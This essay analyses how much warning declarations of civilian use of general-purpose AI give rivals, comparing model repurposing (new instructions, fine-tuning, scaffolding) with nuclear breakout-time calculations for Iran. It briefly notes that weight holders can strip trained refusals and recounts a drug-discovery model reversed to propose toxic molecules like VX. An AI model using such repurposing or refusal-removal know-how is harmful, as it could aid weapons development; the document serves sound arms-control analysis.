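# How much warning a declaration of civilian use gives: repurposing time and breakout time for general-purpose AI

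## What a declaration of civilian use tells a rival, and what it leaves out

In a declaration of civilian use, a state tells others what its artificial intelligence (AI) is for. It might name the ministries, companies and hospitals that run a given model, describe what they use it for, and add that the armed forces do not use it. The hope is that two states competing in AI will fear surprise less if each knows what the other's systems are doing, even though they will go on competing.

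A declaration of civilian use is a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification or a visit that states take to reduce each other's fear of surprise without limiting arms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes such measures, which try to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which sets limits and reductions. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building, a Cold War tool, as something states could take up sooner.

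After the United States and China held a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported the incident channel and the military work. None of these measures limits what either country may build.

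### The security dilemma and dual-use technology

The standard explanation for fear of surprise in international relations is the security dilemma. No higher authority protects states, so each has to provide for its own security, and with imperfect information a state can mistake a rival's defences for preparations to attack. It arms in response, the rival sees it arming, and both end up less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on the balance between offence and defence (whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it) and on whether a state can tell a rival's offensive capabilities from its defensive ones. When states cannot tell, they are more likely to spiral into conflict.

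According to *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a rival assessing AI has to work out whether a hall full of computer chips is used for military work at all before it can sensibly call the chips offensive or defensive.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, built a theory of arms control on that question. They describe dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, where and how states deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. It matters because inspecting a widespread technology reveals a good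 deal besides the item under inspection.

They then went through 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution. Long-range rockets were at first hard to tell apart by military or civilian use, but this became easier. In 1964 the superpowers tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. Outsiders could now tell the two apart, so American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits, even though the missiles were no less dangerous than before.

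A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and from the 1970s both superpowers flew such craft on civilian missions. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of forbidden systems. The Americans replied that they would never use the Shuttle that way, which was in effect a declaration of civilian use, but they could not find a way for the Soviets to check that promise. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they place cyber weapons in it too.

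AI is not among the 24 technologies because the dataset covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples of excluded technologies, and find both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They expect AI to land in the dead zone as well. This is a forecast from their theory, and they warn against reading much into the absence of treaties on the excluded technologies, since states had little to gain from restraint. For technologies in the dead zone, they advise managing behaviour rather than limiting capabilities, but acknowledge that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

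### How a general-purpose model comes to do a particular job

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The models behind commercial chat assistants and coding tools are examples. How much a declaration of civilian use tells a rival about such a model depends on what its owner would have to change to use it for something else.

In the first, broad stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the model and has it predict, for instance, the next word of a passage. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Pre-training takes exceptional amounts of computing power, but Hickey observes that the weights fit into relatively small files, so someone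 could move or steal a model without leaving an obvious trace.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. The computer applies the model's weights, without changing them, to whatever text, image or data arrives. For the most capable models, this happens mostly in large data centres. The same machines could serve a bank's customers in the morning and an army's planning staff in the afternoon, and the building would look the same from outside.

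A prompt is the text given to a model to direct what it does for a particular task. The company or agency running the model usually adds standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and it can replace them in the time it takes to type new ones. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests and monitor their services for misuse, which makes misuse somewhat harder for ordinary customers. A government that holds the weights can remove the trained refusals, as users of openly published models can.

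If instructions are not enough, the owner can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. In Hickey's example, a model learns to recognise objects in general during pre-training, and fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data then teaches it to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. Fine-tuning needs far less data and costs far less than pre-training. Its small, specialised dataset is also better evidence of the owner's intent than the huge, general one used in pre-training.

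Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. A model by itself only produces output, but scaffolding lets it query a database, run a program, read the result and choose its next step. Developers routinely connect models to outside tools, such as the calculation service Wolfram|Alpha. If a developer replaces the calculator and customer records with a program that scans computer networks for weaknesses, the same weights serve a different purpose.

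### Declaring uses and declaring capabilities

States could reassure one another about such models through use-based or capability-based transparency. Use-based transparency means disclosing what AI systems do, for whom and where, but not what they could do. Capability-based transparency means disclosing what the systems can do, or the computing power and training behind them. Hickey proposes a capability-based measure, a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Under the digital version, states would examine each other's models through structured tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

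Governments have a reason to prefer declaring a model's uses to sharing its test results, because it exposes fewer secrets. Test results can show a rival how good a model is, where it fails, and how far ahead or behind its owner is. A list of the hospitals and tax offices that run it shows much less. The difference is small for a model already on sale, because anyone can test it, and Hickey thinks states could share those results at little risk. It is large for unreleased models and for models that a defence ministry has fine-tuned on, say, reconnaissance images.

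A rival learns from a declaration of civilian use what the model is doing now, but very little about what it might do next. The declaration can be false when the state makes it, but even a true one can become false a week later, and honest reporting doesn't protect the rival against that change.

The most prominent recent promise about the use of AI has an unclear scope. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a small strike, but the second might not.

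The Chinese government published its account on the day of the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The text presents this as Xi's own view and contains nothing about military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the leaders' approaches and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

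The general phrase about human control appears in a Chinese document, but the specific commitment on military decisions rests on one American official's spoken report. The two governments made a firmer statement on a narrower subject in November 2024. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House said in a statement after President Biden met Xi in Lima that both leaders wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary echoed this.

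Better drafting would make the 2026 promise clearer, but it would still be a promise about use. In many systems, human approval is a step in the scaffolding, the software around the model. The model recommends a target, and the scaffolding shows the recommendation to an officer and waits for approval. Where software already controls the weapon, someone could delete that step without changing the model.

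### The objection

Hickey gave an early and full account of this difficulty. The "GPT" in his title stands for general-purpose technology. The dilemma he describes is that the same models raise civilian productivity and strengthen the armed forces, so states will want them everywhere, and a rival who watches them spread cannot easily tell what a state intends to do with them. He examines four factors in how a model is made and used, and judges for each how well an outsider could tell civilian from military purposes.

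| Factor | What it covers | Distinguishability, as Hickey judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data, algorithms, computing power | Low for data, very low for algorithms, low to medium for computing power |
| Capabilities | How general the model is, how much it knows of particular fields, how uncertain outsiders are about it | Falls as models become more general, as they improve in key fields, and as uncertainty grows |
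| Use cases | The hardware and software around the model, and the information environment | High for hardware, medium for software and for the information environment |
| Deployment | How far civilian and military versions differ, and how far civilian progress carries over | Rises with specialisation, falls as civilian capabilities spill over |

These are one analyst's judgements and are not based on measurement, but the pattern is still informative. The ambiguity is greatest for data and algorithms, and it lessens where a model is used with specialised military equipment. A missile battery, for example, has a shape, a location and a limited range, whatever software it runs.

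Warning time is linked to what Hickey calls convertibility, the difficulty of turning civilian capabilities into military ones. He includes in this difficulty the research for a particular military application, joining the model to military hardware, testing it in military settings and making it work with existing defence systems. He also considers speed, because the longer a conversion takes, the better others can tell the civilian use from the military one. Vaynman and Volpe likewise argue that a slow conversion gives a rival time to notice the capability before it works.

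Hickey also describes a conversion rate, which is the ratio *y*/*x* when a civilian improvement of *x* per cent improves military capability by *y* per cent. A ratio close to 1 means that military capability improves by almost the same percentage as civilian models. In July 2024 he judged the ratio to be low, because models were not reliable enough for many military settings and armed forces would have to test them and retrain staff. Later models may well have made that judgement out of date. The rate measures how much civilian progress carries over, not how long that takes, so nobody can calculate a warning time from it.

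Set out step by step, the objection to use-based transparency runs as follows.

1. A declaration of civilian use reports what a state's models do now, and not what they could do. (True by definition.)
2. A general-purpose model that does the declared work could also do a forbidden military task, either as it stands or after new instructions, fine-tuning or new scaffolding. (Empirical.)
3. The owner can make those changes within hours or days. (Empirical.)
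4. Once the owner has changed the model, little further work stands between it and military usefulness. (Empirical.)
5. A rival needs longer than all this to notice the change and to do something effective about it. (Empirical.)
6. A declaration reassures a rival only so far as the rival would have time to respond if the declaring state went back on it. (A claim about what reassurance consists of.)

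Conclusion: a declaration that covers general-purpose models gives a rival almost no reassurance.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true, and four of them are factual claims that someone could test. People who state the objection briefly tend to skip from the third premise to the conclusion, as if a model that can do a military task were already a military capability. Hickey's own list of conversion costs is a reason to doubt that. Joining a model to weapons, testing it and fitting it into existing systems are the kind of further work that would be unnecessary if the fourth premise were true. The amount of further work may also vary greatly between tasks, since some military tasks need special equipment and others need little more than a networked computer.

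Another objection to premise 6 is that confidence-building measures can be worth having even when they give no warning. A rival's intelligence service can use a declaration to learn what normal activity looks like, which makes departures easier to spot, and the declaring state risks embarrassment if it breaks its word. Neither benefit helps a government that fears a surprise attack, which is the fear these measures exist to reduce. The premise is too strong as a general account of reassurance, but it is about right for reassurance against surprise.

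### Measuring the warning

Premises 3 to 5 each contain a length of time, so one can replace "almost no warning" with a sum of times. Repurposing latency is the time from the decision to redirect an existing model until it performs the new task. Fielding time is the time from then until the redirected model is in working service with the data, equipment and people the task needs. Breakout time is the sum of the two, from the decision to break a commitment until the forbidden capability is usable. The term comes from nuclear analysis, where it means the time a state would need to produce the material for a bomb.

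Against the breakout time stand two delays on the rival's side. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the rival knows of it. Response time is what the rival then needs to decide and to act effectively. What remains is the warning margin:

**Warning margin = breakout time − detection time − response time**

If the result is negative, warning comes too late. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival needs 20 days to detect a violation and 30 days to respond. It would finish responding 10 days before the capability was ready if the breakout time were 60 days, but 43 days after if it were 7 days. Cutting the breakout time from 7 days to 7 hours would make the rival about 50 days late instead of 43, so the popular claim that a model can be repurposed "within hours" may matter less than it sounds. With a 7-day breakout time, even immediate detection would leave the response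 23 days late.

Subtracting detection time from breakout time somewhat overstates the rival's margin, because the two periods start at different times. Breakout time starts with a decision, which nobody outside can see, and detection time starts with the first act that breaks the commitment. In between, a careful violator will do as much as it can by permitted means, such as collecting data, writing software and training staff on a civilian version. Each day of this lawful preparation takes a day off the rival's margin. Preparation before the decision shortens the breakout time itself.

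The relative importance of these terms differs across three hypothetical cases. In case A, a state takes a model that writes software for civilian customers and uses it to attack computer networks. In case B, it takes a commercial assistant that drafts reports and summarises documents in offices and uses it for military planning and target selection. In case C, it takes data centres that serve civilian customers and uses them to train a stronger model than any it has declared.

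Case A needs little or no special hardware, so its fielding time could be short. It also involves cyber weapons, a field where outsiders already struggle to tell one purpose from another. Case B requires little change to the model, but connecting it to military data, to commanders and eventually to weapons probably takes up most of the breakout time. Case C uses diverted computing power to build a new model instead of giving an existing one a new task. The formula therefore applies without repurposing latency, and the breakout time runs from the decision to divert the computing power until the new model is ready for use.

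## How nuclear analysts calculate breakout time

Since 1946, nuclear analysts have estimated how long a state would need to turn peaceful plants and materials into a weapon. They split the job into steps, estimate how long each would take, and compare the total with the time other states would need to react. Part of this method applies to AI, as do several of the arguments about what its results mean, although the physics does not.

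### Safe and dangerous plants in 1946

Early in 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how to bring atomic energy under international control. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published that March, the board proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous activity and leave nations and companies free to carry on the safe ones.

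The board called a plant safe only if it was physically incapable of helping to make a bomb, even with minimal supervision and whatever its operators wanted. It called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or making these into weapons. A plant also counted as dangerous if "relatively minor operational changes" would let it make bomb material. The board classified plants by what they could do, regardless of the owner's declared purpose. By that standard, a general-purpose model that its owner can redirect with new instructions would probably count as dangerous.

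The board relied on denaturing to classify much of the field as safe. Denaturing mixes the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which has a different atomic weight but the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate the two. The mixture still works as reactor fuel, but nobody knew how to make an effective bomb from it.

The board then estimated how long a state would take to make weapons from a power reactor running on denatured fuel. The state would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive fission products from the fuel, separate the fissile material from the denaturant, and build plants to make the weapons. The board thought it might take two or three years to produce a small number of bombs this way. Such a delay was meant to give other nations warning. In its chapter on the transition to international control, *The Acheson-Lilienthal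 Report* describes the seizure of a plant as "a clear signal of warlike intent" that would leave other nations able to take counter-measures.

Most of those two or three years went on building plants, so the estimate assumed that the state had not already built them. Within weeks, this weakness was addressed by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had sat on Lilienthal's board. Their statement appeared on 9 April in the Department of State's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They expected a state to need between one and three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only "some months" if the plants were ready. They wrote that it would be unwise to rely on denaturing for a delay of as much as a year unless other states could be reasonably sure that no such plants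 existed.

The fuel was the same in both cases, and only the preparation differed. Preparation would also be the only difference if a state prepared lawfully before breaking an AI commitment. The closest AI counterpart to denaturing is filtering dangerous subjects out of a model's training data. The board also wanted the international authority to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous as the technology changed, because "it will not stay fixed".

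### Significant quantities and conversion times

The United Nations never adopted the plan. States kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors cannot be everywhere, so the agency had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss.

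Analysts answer the first question with the "significant quantity". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

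To answer the second question, analysts start from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Inspectors' goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
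| The same inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals in the right-hand column come from the glossary's previous edition, as quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). Under these goals, which are based on the conversion times, inspectors need to check a store of plutonium about once a month and a store of reactor fuel about once a year. The agency allows longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

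For its conversion times, the agency assumes that all the necessary factories exist, that the state has tested its processes (for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute metal), and that it has already built, assembled and tested every non-nuclear component of the weapon. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material to the factory and assemble the bomb. The estimate of 7 to 10 days therefore applies only to a state that has everything except the material.

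Leaving out the time needed to build the weapon makes sense for planning inspections, because an inspector cannot see whether a hidden workshop has finished its detonators, but it would be misleading for forecasting an attack. Anyone who applied the same convention to AI would be assuming that fielding takes almost no time.

Cochran, who worked on nuclear issues for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, checked the shortest of the agency's times against history. Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in July 1945. From the production and shipping dates, he worked out that this took nine days at most, with the rest of the bomb already built and tested. He therefore accepted the agency's estimate of 7 to 10 days but objected to how the agency used it. A monthly check can completely miss work that takes ten days. Even immediate detection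 would not help much, since ten days is too short for diplomatic pressure to work or for the agency's staff to write their report and get it to the Security Council. The strategist Fred Iklé had raised a related question in 1961, when he asked what is supposed to happen after detection. Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not hold any material that can be made into bomb parts this quickly.

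The agency's 2022 glossary defines "detection time" as the time *available* for noticing a step towards a bomb, which makes it a deadline for inspectors. In the warning margin, the term instead means the time that noticing actually takes.

### The one-year figure in the Iran deal

Diplomats popularized the term "breakout time" during the negotiations that led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers. They meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not the time to build the bomb itself. In April 2015 the White House put it at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least a year for at least ten years, in a fact sheet that the Iran Primer quotes in full. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators had been told to aim for that.

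Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90%. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so that the lighter isotope drifts one way and the heavier the other. Each machine achieves very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them in cascades. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Once an analyst knows how many units a bomb's worth requires, the rest is division:

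**Breakout time = separative work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)**

The work needed follows from a standard formula. If *F* kilograms of feed go in, and *P* kilograms of product and *R* kilograms of waste come out, with uranium-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *r*, then

Work = *P*·V(*p*) + *R*·V(*r*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) · ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

A significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the operator starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste, the formula gives about 4,730 units. An analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank, uses about 5,000. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* uses about 4,000, because it assumes a bomb with 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium in its core. In Cochran's calculations,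 raising the share of uranium-235 left in the waste from 0.25% to 0.5% cuts the work from 5,422 units to 4,021 but more than doubles the natural uranium needed.

The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. The Wisconsin Project calculated from years of production data that each had averaged 0.79 units a year, which gives the permitted plant about 4,000 units a year. At that rate, 4,730 units would take a little over 14 months.

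But Iran would also start with some uranium that is already partly enriched. The deal let it keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Making one significant quantity takes about 760 kg of such uranium, so the permitted stock covers roughly a quarter of what is needed and saves about 790 units of enrichment work. That leaves 3,940 units, which would take just under 12 months.

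The American government has not published its own model, but this reconstruction matches the figure officials gave. The result depends heavily on the assumed output of each centrifuge. At one unit per centrifuge, the same calculation gives a little over nine months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a 2015 defence of the deal, treats one unit as a reasonable average and considers it compatible with a year. That holds if the calculation uses the Washington Institute's 5,000 units and ignores the stockpile.

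The cap on the stockpile lengthened breakout time more than the limit on centrifuges did. The Wisconsin Project found that with ample low-enriched uranium, the same 5,060 centrifuges would need only 2.9 months. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium and roughly 9,000 centrifuges operating, and could have broken out in less than two months on the same assumptions. Defense One explained that negotiators could have allowed a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges and kept the breakout time the same.

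The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. The deal would have let Iran bring in better centrifuges after the first decade, and *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that breakout time would drop to four months by year 13.

### From a year to a few days

The United States left the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). In 2021 Iran started enriching to 60%.

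Very little of the work of enriching uranium to 90% remains once it has reached 60%. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and the centrifuges have to remove nearly all of them. At 3.67% there are 26 left, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235. The table below applies the formula to one significant quantity, again with waste at 0.4%. The last column uses Iran's total capacity in September 2022, which *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) estimated at 16,600 units a year.

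| Enrichment of the starting material | Uranium needed | Work left (SWU) | Time at the deal's capacity | Time at the capacity of September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 8,000 kg | 4,730 | 14 months | 3½ months |
| 3.67% | 760 kg | 1,760 | 5 months | 39 days |
| 20% | 127 kg | 490 | 44 days | 11 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 120 | 11 days | 3 days |

These estimates include only the time the centrifuges spend enriching uranium. Rearranging the cascades, filling them with gas and losing some of that gas would all add time. Even so, a state with enough 60% enriched uranium for a weapon has already done about 97% of the enrichment work, and its breakout time is days or a few weeks.

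In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). They went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026). A preliminary peace deal was in place by June (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026), but by September Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described the war as escalating again.

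The bombing removed most of the enrichment capacity used in the formula. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since, so most of the data are missing too. The IAEA's last estimate of the 60% stockpile, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. If the material survived, it amounts to ten significant quantities. This agrees with the experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), who said it could yield up to ten bombs after further processing. Ynet's Hebrew report of the same day quoted a warning that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. That estimate is for a whole weapon, so it is not comparable with the deal's twelve months.

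The IAEA learned almost nothing from Iran's declaration of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and nobody from the agency has seen the plant since. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material.

Iran said that month that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Inspectors did visit the power station at Bushehr in September, but it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding access. Until inspectors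 return to the bombed sites, analysts can only calculate Iran's breakout time by dividing a guessed amount of material by a guessed number of machines.

### What critics say the figure leaves out

The most common complaint is that breakout time doesn't include building the weapon. After making enough enriched gas, Iran would still have to turn it into metal, shape the core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association cites former American officials who thought this would take about a year. It also cites a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. People who treat the six months as the time needed to build a bomb make the danger look far more immediate than it is, and may talk themselves into a military strike.

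Defenders of breakout time can argue that the steps after producing the nuclear material are easier to hide, and the Arms Control Association acknowledges this. A centrifuge hall is large and inspectors know where to find it, whereas a few engineers can machine a uranium core in an ordinary workshop. For a government deciding when to act, producing the material may be the last step it can watch with any confidence, which is a good reason to end the measure there. Because the measure leaves out the later steps, it gives only the minimum time a state needs to build a weapon. The claim that a state can repurpose an AI model "within hours" also gives a minimum, but nobody has yet shown that the later steps are harder to detect for AI. Connecting a model to an air force's targeting system may well be easier to notice than changing its instructions.

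A second group of critics looked at secret plants. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) criticised the Obama administration for showing little sign of demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a store of undeclared centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, American intelligence agencies thought a "sneak-out" through hidden facilities was more likely than an open dash. Such plants can be small. Cochran quotes an estimate by the physicist Marvin Miller that a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, enough for about one bomb, would fit into about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts.

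The deal's supporters replied that a state relying on secret sites alone would take much longer than a year, because it couldn't use its declared machines and material. They also expected inspectors to catch any attempt to use those. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, had objected that Iran could reinstall some 14,000 centrifuges it had in storage. Brookings replied that Iran had never installed many more than 6,000 in a year, and that inspectors would be very unlikely to miss 13,000 extra machines.

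This reply was good in 2015, when a secret plant would have had to start almost from scratch, but it is much weaker against a state with 60% uranium that nobody can account for. Enriching that uranium to finish one bomb's worth takes about 120 units of enrichment work. Iran's newer centrifuges each produce three to five units a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, so 300 to 500 of them could finish in a month. The scientists of 1946 had seen with denatured fuel that a long delay gives no protection if the slow part may already have been done in secret.

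Analysts also disagree about how much material to assume. Cochran and his colleagues argued that the agency's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large for a competent bomb-maker. The Brookings reply was that a country risking everything on its first bomb would use enough material to be sure it worked. Others doubt that any country would break out for a single untested bomb, and making several would take longer. Assuming less material per bomb shortens the estimated breakout time, and assuming several bombs lengthens it. Analysts still follow the convention of one significant quantity mainly because everyone can calculate with it.

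### Latency and hedging

Breakout time measures a state's capability, not its intent. Between 2019 and 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from twelve months to three to six months, yet the US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran told the IAEA about each breach of the nuclear deal in advance and said it would reverse the breaches in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association took this as evidence that Iran was bargaining.

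Nuclear latency is scholars' term for the ability to build a bomb when a country has not built one. Many countries with advanced nuclear industries have it and cause little alarm. Hedging is the deliberate policy of staying close to a bomb without building one. Albright and Stricker, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, trace Iran's hedging to the 1970s, before the revolution, when the country first sought technology that would let it build a bomb if its security seemed to require one.

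Outsiders can sometimes identify a hedger by comparing a plant's capacity with its official purpose. Iran said it enriched uranium for civilian energy, but its plant was far too small for that. The Wisconsin Project calculated that Iran's 9,000 working centrifuges would need 10.7 years to make one year's fuel for the Bushehr power station, which Russia was supplying with fuel anyway. The same centrifuges could make enough uranium for a bomb in 1.6 months.

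This comparison is much less informative for general-purpose AI, because a country could have a commercial reason for almost any number of models. Every country with strong civilian models has some latent military capability, whether or not its government has considered it.

### Which parts of the method a model allows

Breakout calculations work because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or uranium, which can be in only one place at a time and which an inspector can weigh. But Cochran noted that the measurement error at a large plant for reprocessing used fuel is big enough for a state to remove a significant quantity of plutonium in about a month without it showing in the plant's accounts. Model weights are much harder to account for, because their owner can copy them in minutes and use both copies at full strength, and there is no minimum dangerous amount for an inspector to track.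 Finding every declared copy in its place doesn't tell an inspector whether undeclared copies exist.

The rate of production is also known, at least for old machines. A decade of IAEA reports had established how fast an IR-1 centrifuge could enrich uranium, and the Arms Control Association cites a 2015 *New York Times* report that the United States kept a cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions. Estimates became less certain when Iran switched to newer types with no such record. A data centre's computing speed is a comparable rate for AI, but there is no such rate for turning a model's instructions, training or software into a military capability, because that work has no unit of measurement.

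There is also a physical bottleneck, and its importance is clearest when a state redirects an enrichment plant, the nuclear event most like repurposing a model. According to Miller's analysis, which Cochran quotes, a centrifuge plant settles into full production within hours of such a change. In plants of Russian design, operators can make the change from the control room by switching valves. Estimates of Iran's breakout time under the deal were still much longer than a few hours, because the centrifuges would have had to run for most of a year after the switch, and that running time provided the warning.

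Case C, the diversion of data centres to train a stronger model, has the same kind of bottleneck as enrichment. Dividing the number of calculations the new model needs by the number the chips perform per second gives the time required, as a similar division does for centrifuges. In case A (the coding model turned to attacks on networks) and case B (the office assistant turned to military planning), the owner already has the finished model. The long production run is over before the owner decides to break the commitment, much as it is for a state that already holds 60% uranium. Any remaining warning has to come from the redirection itself or from the work of putting the model into service.

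## Timing the redirection of a model: new instructions, further training, new software

The claim that an owner can redirect a model "within hours" is about repurposing latency, the first part of breakout time. The owner can write new instructions, train the model further or change the software around it. Redirection time depends mostly on whether the model can already do the new job.

A well-known demonstration of speed dates from 2021, before general-purpose models were in wide use, and involved a program that did only one thing.

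### Six hours and 40,000 molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. Its MegaSyn software proposed new molecules and used toxicity data to avoid harmful ones. The team reversed that goal, so that the software favoured molecules it predicted to be toxic. They did this for an invited talk at a Swiss conference on scientific advances that might undermine the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

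According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, with open data and a little programming, and produced 40,000 candidates. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Urbina and colleagues report that many of the rest were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

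The computer ran for six hours. That figure excludes the time spent developing MegaSyn, which the company had already finished for its ordinary business, much as the IAEA's conversion times exclude the time spent building factories that a state already has.

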